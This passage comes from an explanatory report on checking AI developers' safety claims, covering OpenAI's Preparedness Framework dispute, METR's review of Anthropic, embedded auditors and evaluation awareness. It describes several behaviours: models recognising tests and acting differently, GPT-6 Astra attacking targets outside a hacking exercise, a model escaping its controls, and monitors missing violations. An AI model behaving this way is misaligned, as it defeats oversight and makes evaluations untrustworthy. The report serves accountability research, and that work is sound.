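The framework's layout gives this reading some support. A table lists the risks in one column and "risk-specific" safeguards in the next. The cybersecurity row contains two risks. People might use a High model for cyberattacks, and a High model that also had long-range autonomy might get around OpenAI's own controls. If each safeguard is meant for one of these risks, the safeguards against misalignment are meant for the second risk, which depends on autonomy.

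But the safeguards in that column have their own conditions, such as "for external deployment", and autonomy is not one of them. A separate table already appears to require a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that has long-range autonomy and a High rating in any category, so the cybersecurity rule would add little if it too applied only to autonomous models.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. An analysis of SB 53 for the California State Assembly lists Encode, under its earlier name, as one of the bill's sponsors, so Calvin was not a neutral reader. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, also concluded that a High rating in cybersecurity "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. The critics' reading fits the text better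 than OpenAI's, though less clearly than Calvin suggests.

The rule concerns large-scale use inside OpenAI, so releasing GPT-5.3-Codex to customers would not by itself have broken it. OpenAI listed the model among those it had deployed internally but did not say how many employees used it. The Midas Project also argued that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. That would have been easy, since SB 53 lets companies revise their frameworks.

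### Did the model have long-range autonomy?

Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, the company still has to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and it used a more lenient standard of proof for this than for cyber capability. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out. For autonomy, OpenAI treated the lack of evidence as enough to conclude that the safeguards were unnecessary. The cybersecurity standard would have required a test that could rule out autonomy, which OpenAI acknowledged it didn't have.

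The system card contains evidence for both sides. In simulated attacks on computer networks, the model succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that this suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers reported that the model was still finding new results after tens of hours. But a scenario counted as a success if at least one of 16 attempts worked, and the simulated networks lacked the active defences of a hardened target. The security company Irregular tested the model on more realistic multi-stage attacks, and it solved none of them.

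An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that "proxy evaluations" and internal experts' judgement had confirmed that the model did not demonstrate long-range autonomy. The system card names one such test, TerminalBench, but does not give the score that would have counted as autonomous, so outsiders can't repeat the assessment. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove its case, because an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a good reason for doubt, but leading a benchmark doesn't show that a model can carry out a whole cyberattack alone.

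Comparing the documents shows fairly firmly what the framework required and what OpenAI had in place, but it can't show whether the model had the ability that OpenAI's defence depends on.

Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* finds that developers' public claims commonly have three main faults. OpenAI's statement about autonomy has all of them: the rule it addresses is ambiguous, the test procedure is incomplete, and the experts' judgements are private.

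### No ruling on the allegation

In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. No official finding on GPT-5.3-Codex seems to have become public by early December 2026. California sued OpenAI on November 16, but over the attack on Hugging Face, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

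That attack revived the question about the safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same protections against misalignment during large-scale internal use. The escape resembled the danger in the framework's risk column, a model that gets around the controls meant to contain it. It doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex could have done the same five months earlier, but it illustrates why it matters whether a company may skip a safeguard because it lacks evidence that the danger has arrived.

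### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI development. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated how close the company was to it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, summarises the threshold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). In this summary, Anthropic reaches the threshold if it observes or expects progress in its models' capabilities at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause of the increase, rather than, say, more computing power.

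In its August 2026 public risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A reader would naturally conclude that the company was below the threshold. Outsiders could not test Anthropic's claim by using Claude, because its truth depended on unreleased models and on how the company's researchers worked.

METR investigated from August 12 to October 29, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It held about 15 interviews and accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it received:

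- measurements from the stages of training, and the computing power that each used
- benchmark scores for internal models
- Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work
- forecasts for a future model
- interviews with relevant staff

METR also read the private version of the August report, and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes how it compared with the public one. Anthropic's private central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

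Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate, but it was misleading because it left out the company's doubt. If a rule takes effect at two, readers need to know that the company considers two plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold by then.

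METR had criticised Anthropic's reasoning on this subject before. In a May review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey about using the models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

### How fast was "about twice"?

METR itself estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. Not everyone on the team agreed, and METR wrote that it would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times.

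The part of the evidence that readers can see is a composite score from many benchmarks, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR calculated that since October 2025 this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before:

| How METR calculated the acceleration | Result |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% range for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
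| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

A method this imprecise cannot distinguish a speed-up of 1.97 from one of 2. A company near such a threshold can therefore choose whether to report being above or below it, unless its framework specifies how to measure the speed-up and what to do when the result is unclear.

Inside access made a clear difference to this estimate. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with no lasting change of pace. The internal models made that explanation much harder to defend. METR also learned when each model became available to most employees, so it could date Anthropic's progress by internal use rather than public launches.

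In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the largest cause of the speed-up. METR attributed roughly 80% of the current speed-up to AI, but called this a subjective and very uncertain judgement. It gave little weight to informal polls on the company's Slack, in which staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. A researcher who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait for the computers to run them.

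METR worked mostly from material that Anthropic gave it. Anthropic provided more access than METR expected, but it could refuse individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received permission to try the unreleased models. Unlike the reviewer of Facebook's housing ads, METR could not ask a judge to order the release of data.

### What Anthropic removed

The published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but warned that readers had to rely on its judgement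 "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since an exact account of what speeds up AI research would be valuable to competitors. But a reader can't tell whether every deletion was necessary for that purpose.

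The benchmark analysis is public, so readers can examine the estimate of 1.9. According to Cotra, METR's reasons for believing that AI is the main cause are redacted, so readers have only METR's conclusion on the second half of Anthropic's threshold. Cotra had not seen the redacted material either.

Cotra nevertheless concluded from the public version that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. A few days earlier, the company had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, so the announcement did not concede that the August report had been wrong. METR's findings may have influenced the decision, but the timing alone doesn't show that they did.

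### The terms of access

METR and similar groups increasingly work inside AI companies as embedded reviewers. Anthropic announced such an arrangement with METR on October 15, 2026. In mid-November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Arrangement | What the reviewer can see | What the company can do to the report |
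|---|---|---|
| METR's review of another part of Anthropic's August report, published October 20 | The internal version of the report | Veto it or redact any part |
| METR's assessment of research at Anthropic, published November 5 | Internal data and staff, though Anthropic could refuse requests | Redact any non-public information |
| Anthropic's terms for six METR staff, announced October 15 | Access much like an employee's | Require some redactions, but not veto it |
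| OpenAI's terms for four organisations, announced in November | Whatever falls within each organisation's agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the METR staff at Anthropic have a workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools. Boero emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the company cannot block their conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and less freedom to publish.

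A right to publish does not guarantee a detailed report, because the more a company shows a reviewer, the more reason it has to delete things. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under the strictest terms in the table. Anthropic could have suppressed the review entirely but removed nothing. However, the reviewers had read only one internal document. The November assessment drew on much more sensitive material and lost most of its best evidence.

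OpenAI's terms differ from Anthropic's mainly in scope and timing. An agreed scope tells each organisation what it may examine, but also lets OpenAI influence which questions go unexamined. If a reviewer studying one model found a problem in how staff used another, the agreement might not cover it. Anthropic's arrangement with METR seems broader, although employees don't see everything in their company either.

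A delay can also make a report less useful. If OpenAI had asked a reviewer to wait three months before publishing an assessment of GPT-5.3-Codex, the public would have read it after the dispute had died down. If the reviewer can refuse, a request to delay gives OpenAI less control than a right to postpone publication. Publishing the maximum delay and the date each reviewer submitted its report would let readers see how OpenAI used this power.

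Outsiders need access to a model to verify claims about how it behaves, but they need information from inside the company to verify claims about how the company works. Having one kind of access does not imply having the other. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*). In the autumn, METR learned far more about how Anthropic conducts research but did not use the unreleased models.

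### Staff who speak freely

Embedded reviewers also depend on employees, who know which records exist and can explain what a number doesn't include. California's regulator did not learn that Volkswagen's cars behaved differently during laboratory tests until an employee ignored instructions to keep quiet.

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gave both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated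 with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the findings of the investigation and the messages that led to it. Both could be partly true. An employee may break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something, even with good reasons, and a company can enforce a legitimate rule in a way that frightens other employees.

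The dismissals matter to outside reviews whichever account is correct. Suppose an OpenAI engineer knows that a monitoring tool misses a certain kind of behaviour, and a reviewer asks whether the tool works. If she isn't sure which details the company allows her to share, her safest answer is a vague one, and the reviewer may never learn that anything was missing. OpenAI signed its agreements with METR and the other organisations about a month after the dismissals. Those agreements would be more useful if staff had clear written permission to answer the reviewers' questions, including in interviews without a manager present.

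### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, offers a scale of four AI Assurance Levels that readers can use to compare a report based on a single document with one based on months of access. The paper defines auditing as work based on deep access to non-public information, so the Midas Project's comparison of two public documents would not count as an audit.

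At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system. At the second, they use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the whole company. They take progressively less for granted at the third and fourth levels, and at the fourth they can rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a starting point for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

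The review by Jurkovic and colleagues reaches the first level at most, because it relied on a single report written by Anthropic. METR's November assessment goes further. The evaluators compared Anthropic's private and public statements, studied data on unreleased models and reached a different judgement from the company's. But they examined only one question, and the second level requires a company-wide view. The arrangement for six METR staff could reach that level if they can follow problems from one team to another. For OpenAI, reaching it depends on whether the scopes of the four organisations together cover the company's main risks.

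None of these arrangements reaches the top two levels. If Anthropic had withheld unfavourable test results from METR, or OpenAI had left a model out of the records it shared, the reviewers might have noticed an inconsistency, but they had no reliable way to rule out such an omission. *Frontier AI Auditing* was written partly by staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would benefit from a larger role for auditors. The limits it describes apply to their own work too.

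Brundage and colleagues also suggest a partial remedy for redactions, in which auditors publish a shortened report and give the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator could then check whether the omitted evidence supports the published conclusion without revealing that evidence to competitors. Mowshowitz supports a more forceful proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

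## Which techniques can check which claims by AI developers

ProPublica exposed Facebook's approval of discriminatory housing ads by buying a few, since anyone could submit an ad and see whether Facebook rejected it. Only Anthropic's staff could see how they worked, so METR needed eleven weeks of internal data and interviews to judge how fast the company's research was speeding up.

The table below rates seven techniques against eight kinds of claim. "Strong" means a well-run check can usually settle the question by itself, and "partial" means it provides useful evidence that needs support from other sources.

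| Claim | Test accounts | Panels and samples of public output | Statistical change tests | Comparing public documents | Leaked or released records | Analysing published figures | Embedded reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safeguard exists | Partial | Partial | None | Partial | Strong | None | Strong |
| It works | Strong | Strong | None | None | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| It lasts | Strong | Strong | Partial | None | Partial | Partial | Partial |
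| A policy text changed | None | None | None | Strong | Partial | None | Strong |
| The policy is enforced | Partial | Partial | None | None | Partial | Partial | Strong |
| The model changed | Partial | Partial | Strong | Partial | Partial | None | Strong |
| An internal procedure was followed | None | None | None | Partial | Partial | None | Strong |
| A hidden customer is restricted | None | None | None | Partial | Partial | None | Partial |

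Test accounts are rated only "partial" for checking whether a safeguard exists, because testers can't tell from a refusal what caused it. They are rated "strong" for checking whether the safeguard works, mainly because testers can use them to document failures.

An embedded reviewer is rated only "partial" for checking whether a safeguard works, because a filter's log leaves out whatever the filter failed to recognise. Facebook's internal count of political groups had the same gap. The reviewer can check whether a safeguard lasts only while the arrangement continues, and the court-ordered reviews of Meta's housing ads were due to end. A statistical change test can run inexpensively for years, but testers can use it only to decide when to repeat their safety questions.

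Test accounts give weaker evidence about an AI developer's enforcement than they did about Facebook's. Facebook decided within minutes whether to run ProPublica's ads, but an AI developer may suspend an account only after weeks of suspicious use, and may not explain why. Records help check claims about policy texts mainly when an old contract quotes wording that no web archive saved.

No technique is rated "strong" for detecting hidden customers. Even a reviewer inside OpenAI might not see what a military unit does with a model it bought through Microsoft. The "strong" rating for using a reviewer to check internal procedures depends on the company handing over complete records, which no existing arrangement can guarantee.

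The analysis of China's organ statistics relied on years of running totals that should have agreed with one another. AI developers publish few such series and often change how they calculate them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released that September, warns that scores from earlier reports are generally not directly comparable.

Satellite images would not help check any of the claims in the table. They worked in Xinjiang because a camp needs walls and watchtowers, which are visible from above, but a data centre looks the same whether or not its servers are running a filter. As in Xinjiang, investigators can still check whether a practice has moved elsewhere, by testing a developer's other products after it restricts one of them.

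### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect emissions tests, but AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming them to. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that two open models internally distinguished test questions from ordinary ones after the first stage of training, before developers had taught them to act as assistants.

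The simplest way to measure whether a model can tell tests from ordinary use is to ask it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models up to five questions about each of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use. One question was whether a subtly wrong answer would have harmed anyone. They then calculated the probability that a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. These scores do not measure how often a model considers, unprompted, whether it is looking at a test.

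Some models write, unprompted, that they may be being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, read the reasoning that GPT-6 Astra wrote before it answered. According to OpenAI, this reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's maximum setting, the figure was 50.6%. Apollo had only three days for its tests and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of another leading model because the model so often wrote that it might be being tested.

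The problem affects Chinese as well as American developers. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports scores from Neo Research for how often a model recognised a fictional test scenario and adjusted its responses. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 60%, Zhipu's GLM 5.1 39% and DeepSeek's V4 Pro 17%. Neo Research attributed DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning.

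A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that trains one copy of Claude to describe the model's internal activity in words, and a second copy to reconstruct that activity from the description. A description counts as good if the reconstruction is accurate. The descriptions indicated test awareness on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, and 16% of the time in a test of destructive actions, even though Claude never voiced suspicion in that test. In real conversations the figure was below 1%. Anthropic warns that the descriptions can be wrong and sometimes invent details, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the contrast between tests and real use is hard to dismiss.

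Heidari and colleagues found a similar gap in six open models. All six internally distinguished tests from real prompts, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers on an honesty test contained no sign of suspicion. An outside tester therefore learns very little from answers that don't mention a test.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then voiced less suspicion and misbehaved more, which suggests that suspicion had been improving its test results. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements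 that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. The share of answers that mention a test therefore doesn't measure how many results misrepresent the model's normal behaviour.

A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* points out that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it thinks there are no real consequences. According to OpenAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute ran into this problem when it gave Astra hard hacking exercises in a simulated network. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 attempts. It often considered that the network might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only because it knew that nobody could be hurt, the result is much weaker evidence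 of what it would do on a real network. The institute was still investigating.

Before-and-after tests can also mislead because newer models tend to recognise tests more often. Suppose that both the old and new versions of a chatbot give harmful answers to 20% of certain requests, but never when they recognise a test. If the old version recognises 28% of the tests, testers will record harmful answers 14.4% of the time. If the new version recognises 41%, they will record 11.8%. The measured rate falls by almost a fifth, although the rate for real users has not changed.

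Most of these measurements come from benchmarks and elaborate simulated emergencies. A plain question such as "Where do I vote?" looks much more like ordinary use, so models were probably less likely to recognize the checks of election referrals as tests. A separate classifier that blocks certain images will also often behave the same way whether or not the main model detects a test. But testers of subtler promises, such as how a chatbot treats a distressed teenager, should take their wording from real conversations where they can. They can measure how test-like their conversations look with the tool by Li and colleagues, which is open and needs only API access. A panel avoids the problem because its members use the product for their own purposes.

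Even with deeper access to a model, evaluators can't be sure that its behaviour in tests is representative. The UK AI Security Institute found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but said it could not rule out that awareness of the test had affected their behaviour.

### Risks to testers and rights of access

A company can also stop an outside check by closing the tester's account. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of the researchers who ran New York University's Ad Observatory, a project whose volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the political ads they were shown. Facebook said its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required it to protect users' privacy. An FTC official replied that the settlement did not rule out exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

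Other companies have gone to court. In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had published critical reports about hate speech on the network. X accused the group of breaking its terms of service by collecting posts automatically, and blamed it for lost advertising income. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. The group had spent almost eight months defending itself before the dismissal, and the ruling did not give researchers a general right to ignore a website's terms.

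Tests of AI products can easily break the developer's terms of use. OpenAI's terms, for example, have required accurate registration details and forbidden users from extracting output automatically or bypassing safety measures. A tester who registers as a fictional 15-year-old, sends prompts with a script and tries to get around a filter could break all three rules. If the developer suspends the accounts that send the most worrying requests, results from the remaining accounts will understate the problems, and testers will lose the histories they need for a later comparison.

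In 2024 Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed that AI developers offer good-faith safety researchers a safe harbour that combines a promise not to sue with protection against account suspension. A promise not to sue would not have helped the Ad Observatory, because Facebook could suspend its researchers' accounts without going to court. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that policymakers and developers create safe harbours, but only for auditors who follow established good practice, so that the protection does not excuse careless or harmful work. If a developer alone decides which researchers qualify, it could exclude its critics.

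Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives vetted researchers a right to request internal data from designated very large platforms and search engines to study risks to society and the measures taken against those risks. For example, a researcher could ask X what share of requests for sexualised images its new block had stopped. A separate provision covers data that is already public.

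Whether these rights apply to a chatbot depends on where it runs. X is a designated platform, so the rights can cover Grok's public account there. But in January 2026 AI Forensics pointed out that the DSA did not cover Grok's own website and apps, which produced the more explicit material. For the rights to apply to a standalone chatbot, it would have to qualify as a type of service the DSA regulates, and the European Commission would have to designate it. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, far above the 45 million threshold for designation, but a designation based on search might not give researchers data about private conversations that involve no search. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission inspect models but gives independent researchers no such power.

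### Checking a figure that the developer published

Developers often support a claimed improvement with their own measurements. A main safety finding in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra is that the model triggered 53% fewer serious warning flags than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same coding tasks. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding tool. It had both models write the next turn of each conversation, keeping the earlier turns fixed, while another AI model simulated the software tools' responses. A monitoring model then looked for misbehaviour and rated it serious if a reasonable user would not expect it and would strongly object, as when a model deletes cloud data without asking.

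Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73. These figures come with a denominator and a comparison, unlike OpenAI's count of a million election referrals. If both models were equally likely to be flagged, chance would produce a gap this wide less than once in a thousand trials. However, a flag may not mean the same thing for both models.

OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning. The same system card reports that Astra's reasoning is often shorter and less likely to contain incriminating information, so some of the fall in flags could be because Astra's reasoning revealed less rather than because Astra behaved better. Astra also voiced awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had done so, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check is useful, but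 it can't exclude tasks in which a model was aware of the test without saying so.

To check the 53% properly, an outsider would need:

- a random sample of the original tasks, with confidential code replaced where necessary
- the exact model versions, system prompts and reasoning settings
- both models' actions and reasoning on all the flagged tasks and on a sample of the others
- the monitoring model's version and full instructions
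- the judgements of human graders who did not know which model had produced each answer
- the monitor's rate of missed violations, measured separately for Astra and Sol
- a list of every run of the test, including any that OpenAI discarded, and the reasons

The number of violations that the monitor missed is hard to estimate. If graders read 3,000 tasks that the monitor had not flagged and found nothing wrong, up to 0.1% of the unflagged tasks could still contain a serious violation. That is about 54 tasks, more than the 34 that the monitor caught. A better test would plant known violations among the tasks and count how many the monitor flagged. OpenAI is unlikely to publish its employees' conversations, but an embedded reviewer could run this test and publish the totals.

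Readers also need a record of corrections. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of health evaluations on September 22, nearly three weeks after publication, because it had configured the original test wrongly, according to the system card's change log. Disclosing the correction was good practice. The error also shows why the settings matter, since a wrong one can change a published result without anyone intending to mislead.

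### A plan for checking one safeguard

Suppose the company in the weight-loss example announces on March 1 that, from April 1, its chatbot app will stop giving weight-loss plans to users whose account birth date makes them under 18. A newsroom could check this promise with about 100 accounts.

The newsroom first asks the company which countries and subscriptions the change covers, whether every account gets it at once, how long a new account takes to activate, and what counts as a plan. The newsroom does not reveal its accounts or questions. If the company doesn't answer, the newsroom uses its own definition of a plan, such as any daily calorie target or meal schedule meant for losing weight.

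Before collecting any data, the testers predict in writing that, if the company keeps its promise, no teenager's account will receive a plan after April 1 and the rate for adults will stay within ten percentage points of the baseline. They deposit this prediction, the questions and the scoring rules with a public registry, which records the date and keeps the file sealed until publication so that the company can't prepare for the questions.

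By mid-March, several testers have opened 50 accounts with a fifteen-year-old's birth date and 50 with an adult's, plus a few spares in case the company closes some. A lawyer has reviewed the terms of service. The testers first use each account to ask ordinary questions about homework or work, so that it has some history. In each round, they then make six requests about losing weight from each account, each in a new chat with memory switched off. That gives 300 requests per age group per round, enough to put an upper limit of about 1% on the estimated failure rate if no answer fails. The testers base the wording on questions posted in public forums.

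They run two baseline rounds in the second half of March to measure how much the results vary by chance. Two graders score the answers without knowing the date or the account's age. They run the first round after the change in mid-April, once the activation period has passed.

To prove that the safeguard was active, the testers record the screen showing the account's age setting, the app version and the model's name. They record the name because some services switch models partway through. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing company Artificial Analysis evaluated Claude Fable 5, about 8% of tasks fell back to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. The testers also send from each teenager's account one request that the company has given as an example of what it blocks. If the model responds with a plan, they count that account separately and ask the company whether the safeguard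 should have been active.

The adult accounts are the main comparison. The testers also put the same questions to a rival chatbot on accounts registered to teenagers, to find out whether a stricter limit is achievable. A few harmless questions, such as what to eat before a football match, would reveal a filter that blocks too much. If teenagers and adults both received plans 60% of the time before April, the main results might look like this:

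| Teenagers' accounts after April 1 | Adults' accounts after April 1 | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | The safeguard works on accounts with an honest birth date |
| 0% | 0% | The company changed the chatbot for everyone |
| 20% | 60% | A safeguard exists, but the company has not kept its promise |
| 60% | 60% | The safeguard is inactive or does not work |

In early May, the newsroom sends the company its method, its totals and several dated transcripts, and gives it ten working days to reply. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving a company a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting it influence the conclusions. If the company objects that the filter had not reached the test accounts, the newsroom can check that claim against the recordings and what the company said in March. The newsroom publishes the company's reply in full and corrects any mistakes.

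The testers leave half of their questions out of the published article and use them for retests in July, October and the following April, and within two weeks of any new model. If the model now refuses the published questions but still produces plans in response to the unpublished ones, the company has probably fixed only the examples it saw. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. The newsroom can do the same by stating the tested model version at the top of its article and marking the result as out of date when the company replaces that model.
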